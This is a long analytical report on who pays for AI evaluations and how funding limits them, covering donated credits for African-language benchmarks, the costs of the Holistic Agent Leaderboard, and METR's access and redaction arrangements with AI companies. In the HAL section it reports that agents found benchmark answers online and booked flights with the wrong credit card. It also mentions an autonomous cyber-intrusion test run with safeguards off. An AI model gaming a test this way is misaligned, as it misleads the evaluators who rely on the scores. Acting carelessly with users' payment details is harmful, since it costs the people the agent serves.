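Britain's next supercomputer should suit evaluators better, because most evaluation consists of running models and some of the hardware would be designed for running models and agents instead of training them. The government plans to spend £750 million on the machine and open its first phase in early 2028, according to the *Expression of Interest* (2026) from DSIT, its technology department. DSIT will keep control of the access policy and could decide before the machine opens to reserve time for evaluators.

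## African language benchmarks built on donated credits

Companies that give away credits publish little about how recipients use them. Researchers who test how well AI models handle African languages have left a better record, because they name their donors in their papers. Many belong to Masakhane, a grassroots research community for African languages, and they ran several of their benchmarks with credits from the companies whose models they were testing.

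Adan and colleagues used such records to study how much control these evaluators have. They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project independently and discussed disagreements until they agreed, but they didn't report how often they had disagreed. One author, Benjamin Rosman, also co-wrote the paper on InkubaLM, a language model that was one of the 12 projects, so an outside coder would have been useful.

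### Who designs the test and who controls its resources

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test and how, including what counts as harm and how to score answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. A team can have one without the other. For example, researchers might design a safety test in Hausa but be unable to run it unless a company gives them credits.

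They then rated how independent the African participants were. A team with "partial" independence controls the design and publication of its work but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A team with "high" independence also controls its testing and is limited only by its resources.

African teams designed and ran six of the 12 projects. The other six were Kenya's contributions to two international tests, two medical studies designed elsewhere, and two reviews that didn't run any models. For one of the medical studies, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans and a team in Barcelona did the analysis. The team needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a need for expensive hardware didn't keep the hospitals from doing more.

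### IrokoBench

For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) had professional translators put three English tests into up to 17 African languages. The first requires judging whether one sentence follows from another, the second consists of school mathematics problems, and the third has multiple-choice questions on five subjects. The translation took about two months. The team paid $356 in Nigeria and $550 in South Africa for 1,020 items from the first test.

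API credits can't pay translators, so the project also needed cash. It got support from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, and from four companies. OpenAI's credits paid for the tests of GPT models. Google's cloud credits paid for the tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so at least some of Google's academic credits cover its closed models. Oracle gave computing credits, and Cohere's research arm gave a grant. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus but didn't name a donor for it.

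A benchmark in this many languages uses up credits quickly. The three tests together have 1,350 questions per language. Running them in 16 African languages, English and French, with five different wordings of the instructions, takes about 120,000 requests per model. If each request cost as much as a question in the hypothetical medical test, one run on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $10,200, ten times OpenAI's largest research grant. The benchmark's questions are shorter than the medical ones, but Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models cost more per unit of useful output in languages with little training data.

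The results were unfavorable to the donors. GPT-4o, the best model, averaged 59 percent in the African languages and 87 percent in English. On the mathematics problems, it scored 84 percent in English and 9 percent in Ewe, a West African language. The best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 37 percent in the African languages.

The team had no long-term access to computing or models, so it couldn't count on repeating the tests. But it published the questions, which let other people run the tests themselves. For instance, *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports scores on the same tests for several models the original team hadn't included.

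### AfroBench and its cheaper version

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is broader, with 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. The project dates from 2023, but the researchers have since added newer models. They spent about $2,500 each on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $1,200 on Together AI, a company that runs open-weight models for a fee. These costs limited which models they could test, and they acknowledge that this biased their selection.

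In the main evaluation they tested only two closed models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, and both companies had given them credits. They left out Claude, which IrokoBench had included. They don't say they chose the models because of the credits, and both were obvious choices at the time. But when researchers are short of money, they are less likely to test models from a company that gives no credits.

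The team also made a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, to reduce the cost of testing new models. It has seven datasets in 14 African languages and English. Based on the dataset sizes in the paper, it is about a sixth the size of the full benchmark. If the cost falls in proportion, testing GPT-4o would cost roughly $400 instead of $2,500, which one OpenAI grant would cover.

AfroBench-Lite let the team repeat part of its work on later models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. But it leaves out 50 languages, including Fon. If a new model handled Swahili better but Fon worse, AfroBench-Lite would show only the improvement.

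AfroBench's full results are old. Its public leaderboard, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leaders, and the version of GPT-4o in the full results is from August 2024. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, April 2026) still used AfroBench to answer its title question.

### Uhura and OpenAI's part in it

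OpenAI was much more involved in Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages. Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) thank the company for API credits and for supporting the creation of the datasets. Three of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper says discussions with other OpenAI staff "helped shape our research direction." Adan and colleagues also list Anthropic's credit program as a source of support for Uhura, but the Uhura paper's acknowledgments don't mention Anthropic.

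Adan and colleagues judged that Africans led the design, but "partial" seems a fairer rating. Masakhane members were among the lead authors, and translators recruited through the community did the translation. However, design authority includes deciding what to test, and the team credits OpenAI staff with influencing its direction.

The team translated two English tests, one of school science and one of whether models repeat common misconceptions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on both. On the science questions, it averaged 92 percent in the African languages, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4o and 74 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers have reason to be a little suspicious when a donor's model scores highest on a test that the donor's staff helped write. But the same paper reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95 percent in English to 50 percent in the African languages,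 and the questions are public, so anyone can check the scores.

The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. One is about what happens if you fly the US flag at night. Translators also objected to "Is it true that Africa is the country with the most poverty?" A test built in Nigeria or Kenya would probably have covered false beliefs common there. Nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI insisted on English tests, and IrokoBench translated English tests too. Translation is cheaper than writing a test from scratch and allows a direct comparison with English.

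Even with OpenAI's support, the team left o1-preview out of an experiment on whether worked examples help the models, because that model was too expensive to run.

### Projects that ran models themselves

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, studied how much recorded speech developers need to build a speech recognizer for an African language. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), Akera, Nafula and colleagues trained versions of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model, on 1 to 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda. The word error rate fell from 44 percent before this training to 12.5 percent with 50 hours of speech, 9.8 percent with 200 and 7.1 percent with all 1,400.

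According to Adan and colleagues, a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the computing, which took about 20 GPU-hours in total. That figure looks wrong, because the training times from Akera and colleagues add up to about 86 hours, and the longest run alone took about 20. Testing the models took another 27 hours. If each run used one chip, the whole Kinyarwanda experiment would still cost only about $450 at the assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour.

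Sunbird needed no company's approval to publish, and it released its code and models. It can repeat the work whenever it has enough computing power, because nobody can revoke its downloaded copy of Whisper. Other researchers have since studied the same question with other models. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that one of them, MMS, barely improved when its training data grew from 150 to 450 hours.

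SAfriSenti is a collection of tweets in five Southern African languages, which researchers in Johannesburg used to test whether models could recognize positive and negative feelings. Adan and colleagues report that the team had no dedicated funding and used university computers and paid cloud services. Mabokela, Primus and Celik (2025) write in *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models* that they kept labor costs down by having software guess each tweet's label from its emojis and emotional words before unpaid native speakers checked it. The team adapted existing models instead of training new ones, and made the collection public.

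Adan and colleagues gave both projects their highest rating for independence, but SAfriSenti's team didn't control everything it needed. The team collected its tweets through Twitter's academic API between late 2021 and early 2023, before the platform changed its rules. It can test new models on the tweets it has, but it can't assume it could collect more the same way. Since Adan and colleagues count data as infrastructure, they should have taken this reliance on Twitter into account.

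*InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) presents a small language model for African languages, which the South African company Lelapa AI trained on eight chips paid for with Microsoft credits. Adan and colleagues included it because the developers also tested it on six tasks. Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits, but it can't undo the model's release. *Lugha-Llama* later reported that InkubaLM averaged 32.9 percent on IrokoBench's sentence test, where guessing would score about 33 percent. *Africa's First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*, from Lelapa AI, describes a contest in which one entrant shrank the model to a tenth of its size.

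### Does independence require control of infrastructure?

Adan and colleagues' main finding is that teams that controlled design were never more than partly independent unless they also controlled their infrastructure. The table gives the study's ratings for the six projects that African teams ran, all rated as African-led in design.

| Project | Main support | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
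|---|---|---|---|
| IrokoBench | Lacuna Fund and four companies | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Google and OpenAI credits, Microsoft and Canadian research funding | External | Partial |
| Uhura | OpenAI credits and support for datasets | External | Partial |
| InkubaLM | Microsoft credits | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Hewlett Foundation grant | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | University computers and paid cloud services | African-led | High |

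Most of the pattern follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues concede that the link is "partly built into the definitions," because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They argue that the cases still add the finding about design. But under their definitions, a team that designs its own test and runs it on a company's credits can't be rated "high," even if the company never interferes and renews the credits every year.

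They also seem inconsistent in applying their rule that credits give only partial control. They rated InkubaLM's credits "partial" but rated the three benchmarks that ran on credits "external," even though IrokoBench and AfroBench also had grants. A reasonable defense is that the three benchmarks relied on companies for closed models as well as for money, but that isn't part of the rule. If the benchmarks were also rated "partial," the only projects with design authority and no infrastructure authority would be the two reviews that ran no models, and the main finding would no longer rest on any test of a model.

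The type of model may explain the ratings better than the source of funding. Sunbird and SAfriSenti used downloadable models, while the three benchmarks also tested closed ones. If Sunbird had spent its grant testing GPT-4o, OpenAI could still have suspended its account. Separating the two effects would require comparing a team with cash and a team with credits that tested the same closed model, and none of the 12 projects allows that comparison.

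Adan and colleagues count grants as full control, which is partly fair. A foundation usually has no stake in whether GPT-4o does well in Yoruba. But grants also end, and a one-year grant gives a team no more continuity than OpenAI's 12-month credits. A grant can also come partly from a developer. Google's charitable arm co-founded the Lacuna Fund, which supported IrokoBench's tests of Google's models. It would be better to rate separately whether the donor can withdraw the support early, how long it lasts, and whether the donor has an interest in the result.

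A sample of 12 projects is too small for statistical analysis, and Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which seldom reveal private pressure. The sample also includes only projects that left a public record, so it would miss a test that never happened because a company refused a researcher's request for credits.

All three teams published unwelcome results about their donors' models, and none of the papers reports interference. The lack of reported interference is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers who hope for more credits have a reason not to complain. The clearest harm in the papers comes from the shortage of credits, which led the teams to test fewer models and try fewer settings, and left them with no assurance that they could test the next generation.

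### Joint tests by government institutes

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that a network of government AI institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. In the second, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models in ten languages on its own platform. Kenya's staff labeled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language.

Kenya had a larger role in the third test, which covered AI agents. Its staff wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them, but Singapore ran the tasks and led the scoring. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests, so national wealth can't fully explain which countries ran them. The public reports may have left out some work, and either country may have preferred its role.

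In the third test, software graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of answers, depending on the grading model, and for most types of risk they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice bad grades in Kiswahili, but under this division of work they controlled neither the graders nor the platform. Both models in the second test were open-weight, so with some computing time Kenya could probably have rerun the Kiswahili part itself, without asking either developer for access.

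## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and what a grant buys

Most of the African language benchmarks score a model's answers to questions. Testing agents costs far more, and the best public record of how much comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes testing nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, so the average attempt cost about $1.84.

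### How HAL works

The benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. To attempt them, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. The same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another, so HAL scores each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark separately.

HAL's software runs tasks on hundreds of rented machines at once, cutting weeks of work to hours. It also logs every model call and its price. The team then had another model read about a tenth of the logs, looking for behavior not reflected in the scores. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online, and other agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

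The team also found from the logs that some of the worked examples in the official scaffold for an airline customer-service test were real questions from the test. It had to throw away the results of runs that had cost $1,000, enough to use up the whole grant of a group relying on OpenAI's research credits.

### Who paid for HAL

Kapoor and colleagues thank the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences and two AI programs at Princeton. They also thank OpenAI for API credits to evaluate its models, but don't give the amount. Four of the nine models were OpenAI's. The other five came from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The acknowledgments mention no credits from those companies, so the grants presumably paid for most of the tests of those five models.

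Money still limited what the team could test. It skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, because it expected the runs to cost about $20,000, and tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The most expensive run on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, used OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's credits may have covered it. The two cases aren't closely comparable, since the skipped test would have cost about seven times as much as the o3 run. But anyone comparing the companies' strongest models on these web tasks will find no result for Anthropic's.

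Even with enough money, the team might have had to wait, because Anthropic limited customers in its highest tier to $5,000 of spending a month by default. Without special approval to spend more, a $20,000 test would take four months.

### The price of one run

HAL covers nine models and nine benchmarks, which makes 81 pairs, at an average cost of about $494 per pair. The team ran many pairs more than once because it tried some models with two scaffolds or with different amounts of reasoning. It made 186 runs in all, at an average cost of about $215 per run.

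*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a later total of $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 each. Ndzomga is a coauthor of the HAL paper and took the prices from HAL's own records, so this isn't really an independent reproduction, although the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, calls it one in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

Costs vary greatly around these averages. The table shows how many complete runs $1,000 would buy on seven of the benchmarks, based on Ndzomga's March 2026 figures.

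| Benchmark | Tasks | Median run | Median runs for $1,000 | Dearest run | Dearest runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | 45 | $180 | 5 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | 17 | $276 | 3 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | 15 | $510 | 1 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | 14 | $625 | 1 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | 7 | $2,829 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | 6 | $1,600 | 0 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | 3 | $1,610 | 0 |

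The median costs of the seven benchmarks add up to $790, so $1,000 would pay to run one typical agent once on all of them. The same amount would cover about a third of the most expensive GAIA run.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. In that GAIA run, o3 solved 28.5 percent of the tasks, while another agent solved 57.6 percent for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with GPT-5 scored 42 percent and cost $171, while another with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40 percent and cost $1,577. An evaluator with a small grant should therefore try several scaffolds on a handful of tasks before paying for a full run.

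### Newer prices

HAL's original prices date from September 2025, and better models have since replaced the ones it tested. On September 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on its general index at the highest reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score for $7.63 per task. Astra cost $7.09 per task on the company's coding-agent tasks.

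At $7.09 a task, a 50-task benchmark would cost about $355 per run. That is roughly twice the median cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 tasks about fixing software bugs. This suggests that testing the newest agents hasn't become cheap, though the two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast prices have risen. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later, costs 20 percent less per token.

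Some capable models are much cheaper. In a chart that Willison discusses, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about $0.028 per task, while the models that scored higher cost $0.40 to $3. With $1,000, a group could run about 35,000 tasks on the DeepSeek model or about 300 on GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort.

Benchmarks that imitate research cost the most. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. In April 2026, the EvalEval Coalition estimated that one evaluation using OpenAI's older o1 model costs about $9,500. The attempts cost about $8,000, or $400 per paper, and grading by a second model adds $1,320. Most of the rest pays for machines. Because many groups couldn't afford the full version, OpenAI also made one that doesn't run the agent's code and costs about $4,200.

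A run of MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 GPU-hours plus API use and costs about $5,500 in total. A full award under Britain's Gateway scheme would cover the GPU time for five such runs, but not the API use.

### From one run to a comparison

The cost of a comparison is roughly:

models × benchmarks × repeats × price per cell

For HAL this gives 9 × 9 × 1 × $494, or about $40,000. The EvalEval Coalition calculates that eight repeats would raise the bill to about $320,000. The extra runs show whether an agent is reliable. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed in all eight runs. A company planning to use the agent with customers probably cares more about the lower figure. By April 2026, HAL had paused testing new models to work on reliability.

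OpenAI's $1,000 grant buys two cells at HAL's average cost, with no repeats. The $16,000 request that NAIRR's trainers cite as excellent would buy 32. The $1 million that OpenAI pledged to NAIRR would buy 25 complete sweeps, or three with eight repeats.

OpenAI's credits would cover only the 36 of 81 cells that involve its models. If every model cost the same to test, about $22,000 of each sweep's cost would have to come from other sources. Connecticut's multi-company awards typically do not exceed $25,000, enough for about 50 cells at the average cost.

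### What a small budget costs in precision

Testing on fewer tasks makes a score less certain. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent scores 50 percent on 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so its success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 tasks, which would cost about $2,700 at $7.09 each.

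Repeating the same tasks narrows the margin of error less than adding new ones. Repeats average out the agent's luck on each task, but not the luck of which 50 tasks are in the benchmark. If each kind of luck accounts for half of the variance, eight runs of each task would narrow the margin from 14 points to about 10. A single run on 400 different tasks would cost the same and narrow it to 5.

Repeats are better value for an evaluator who only wants to know how an agent does on these particular tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty. Under the same assumption, eight repeats would cut the margin of error from about 10 points to 3.5. The best use of a grant therefore depends on what the group wants to claim, which it should decide before spending any of it.

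Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results come from single runs because of cost. Small gaps on the leaderboard may therefore be luck. For example, the two-point gap on Online Mind2Web is smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is more than 5 points even with 300 tasks. The ninefold difference in price is much too large to dismiss as luck.

### Testing on fewer tasks

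Evaluators can often shrink a fixed set of questions to a small fraction of its size. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers cut the computing for HELM, Stanford's 2022 benchmark, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Another team used 100 questions to estimate the full score on MMLU, a 14,000-question test of general knowledge, to within about 2 percent. A hundredfold cut would reduce the cost of the most expensive HELM evaluation from $10,926 to about $109.

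This works because many questions give the evaluator the same information about a model. It works less well for finding rare failures. An evaluator who uses 100 questions will probably miss a mistake that a model makes once in a thousand answers, and in medicine, finding that mistake might be the main reason for the test.

Reasoning models have also made benchmarks with fixed questions more expensive to run. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that around early 2025 Artificial Analysis spent $109 running seven popular benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 running them on o1, a reasoning model. Cutting the number of questions therefore saves more money than it did before reasoning models.

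Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents solved, because a task that every agent solves, or every agent fails, can't separate good agents from bad ones. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but less than 0.05 when p is 0.95.

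Ndzomga tested the filter on records from eight benchmarks, using some agents' results to choose tasks and then ranking other agents on those tasks. On the seven benchmarks with enough tasks of medium difficulty, the filter removed 44 to 70 percent of tasks. Rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, even for agents with scaffolds not represented in the first group. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable.

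On the six HAL benchmarks where the filter worked, it cuts the median price of testing one agent from $723 to about $276. A $1,000 grant would then cover three agents instead of one, so the recipient could compare them. The EvalEval Coalition describes the saving as a factor of 2 to 3.5, though Ndzomga's figures give 1.8 to 3.3.

Someone first has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark to find the tasks of medium difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, that would cost roughly $800 to $1,600 at the median price, so a small group would save money only if others had already published their results. The selection can also become useless after a large jump in ability, which is when people most want to test a new model.

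The filter is a poor choice for many safety evaluations because it drops the hardest tasks by design. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities may care most about the first model to solve a task that every earlier model failed. Removing that task would barely change the ranking, but the evaluator would miss that result.

### Other ways to save money

Evaluators can also reduce how long a model thinks. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort, a quarter of the cost at the highest setting. Low effort is sometimes good enough. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, although all the models they compared are now old.

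However, limiting an agent's compute can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the usual compute caps changes an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator who stops each attempt at $5 to make a grant last might report that a model can't do something it would have done for $50. This bias is more worrying than a wide margin of error because it always understates the model's capability.

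Waiting saves money too. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the price of a given level of performance falls between nine-fold and 900-fold a year. A group that wants to study a known weakness could therefore repeat an expensive test cheaply on a later model of similar ability. But waiting doesn't help people who need to know about the newest model before millions of people use it.

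Finally, evaluators can share results. Ndzomga could study 242 runs without paying for them because HAL publishes how each agent did on each task. Most benchmark teams publish only total scores. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project gives evaluators a common format for their records, so that a second group can spend its money on new tests instead of repeating old ones.

The coalition argues that using results from expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking those benchmarks combined. That seems too strong, since using each result twice saves half the cost, and Ndzomga's filter alone saves about as much on the benchmarks it suits. But sharing results doesn't discard any tasks, and evaluators can both share results and shrink benchmarks.

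Shared results can become outdated without anyone noticing. The hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek's R1 with a newer version under the same name, so runs from before and after the change aren't comparable. Sharing also puts the benchmark at risk, since agents that can search the web may find the published answers. Evaluators could reduce that risk by giving full logs only to other researchers.

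### When money isn't the main obstacle

Some important evaluations use surprisingly little API time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that an agent has to break into without human help. It is the institute's hardest test of this kind, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429. If the averages were close to the medians, these 23 runs cost less than $7,000 in total, about a sixth of HAL's bill. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts would add to that total.

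But AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The salaries for this work must have cost far more than the tokens.

AISI also had access that ordinary researchers don't get. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off. A researcher with $1,000 in OpenAI credits could afford five attempts at the median price. But the credits work only on public models, so the researcher would mostly learn whether the safeguards hold, which is useful but doesn't show what the model can do without them.

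An outside group could still do useful work of this kind if AISI let it use the network and OpenAI gave it suitable access. Neither would use many tokens. The main drawbacks would be the staff time required and the security risk of letting more people use a model without safeguards, which is a good reason to limit the number of groups but not necessarily to allow only governments.

### Which evaluations a grant can cover

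It is usually cheaper to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. One successful break-in proves that an agent is capable of it. If five attempts all fail, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent. The upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of failed attempts. Getting the limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row. At $168 each, that would cost about $50,000, which is as much as Anthropic's largest science grant.

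Single questions are much cheaper. The hypothetical medical test costs about 8 cents per question on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the group could ask 3,000 questions for about $250. If it found no dangerous answers, it could conclude that they probably occur less than once in a thousand questions of that type. A $1,000 grant would cover this and leave money for trial runs.

The existing small grants are therefore enough for many studies of how one company's models answer questions, including studies of fairly rare mistakes. They can also pay for showing that an agent can do something harmful, if the usage policy allows it, or for roughly ranking a few agents on a cheap benchmark. Reliably comparing several companies' best agents, or showing that an agent almost never does something dangerous, may take tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars that no single developer controls. At present that mostly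 means a grant from a foundation or a government.

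## METR and Epoch AI, evaluators that work with company support

An evaluator can depend on a company for money, access, and permission to publish. A foundation grant can replace the company's credits, but only the company can provide access to an unreleased model or its internal records, and it usually wants some control over what the evaluator then publishes.

METR and Epoch AI have depended on AI companies in different ways. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no payment from AI companies but needs access that only they can give. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, can run most of its tests on public models, but OpenAI funded its best-known benchmark under a contract that kept the funding secret for a time.

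### Who pays METR

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from people who work at frontier companies, but its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

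METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens," which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it tokens and access. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and said several companies provided this access even when METR wasn't evaluating a particular model.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that refusing cash means little when METR accepts tokens worth millions of dollars, since tokens are the main thing these companies sell. This is a fair objection to calling METR financially independent. But METR could probably continue its work without the free tokens, although replacing them would be expensive. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for HAL's whole leaderboard more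 than 1,700 times at HAL's average prices. An annual figure for the value of each company's tokens would show how large the gift is.

Gyges also notes that the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded a program at the RAND Corporation that then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits there is no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, this seems a minor worry because METR has enough other donors.

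Some evaluators think companies should pay for evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation and for modeling the field on larger, established industries. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and donors may not want to fund tests of every new model forever. But an evaluator that depends on fees could lose income by writing a harsh report, and METR avoids that problem.

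### Permission to publish

METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is an early example of a company controlling publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because the company had shared sensitive information with METR. METR disclosed this condition in the report and said it had not applied to its other published reports. METR tested the model before its release, saw its written reasoning, and received OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about its development. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk of the kinds METR examined.

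METR has since worked under several arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's repost of METR's announcement, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

The terms were much worse for a review of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none to the conclusions.

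Two weeks later, Anthropic redacted a great deal, even though the terms formally gave it less power. This was probably because the later work drew on far more sensitive data, whereas the earlier review used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

### The November 2026 assessment

In the later work, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

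METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said the confidential information could accelerate other developers. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. METR did so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

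These terms are better than those for the GPT-5 report, which OpenAI had to approve as a whole. But readers can check much less of the Anthropic study's result. Once GPT-5 was on sale, anyone with enough credits could give it similar tasks and compare the scores, whereas no outsider can repeat the Anthropic study without Anthropic's data.

METR published estimates based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. These figures alone suggest that progress has sped up but leave it unclear whether the pace has doubled.

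METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts might read the same data differently, so it matters that nobody else can see it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), which may be true.

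Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, requested the unredacted report for his committee on November 27, and Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) told Byrne that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and conceded that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

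Byrne's second request seems reasonable. Anthropic wants to keep the information from competitors, and a committee that reads it in confidence isn't a competitor. The committee could leak it, but Anthropic already accepted some risk of a leak by sharing the data with METR, which had two security incidents earlier in 2026. METR believes the attackers didn't reach anything sensitive.

### Criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

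METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

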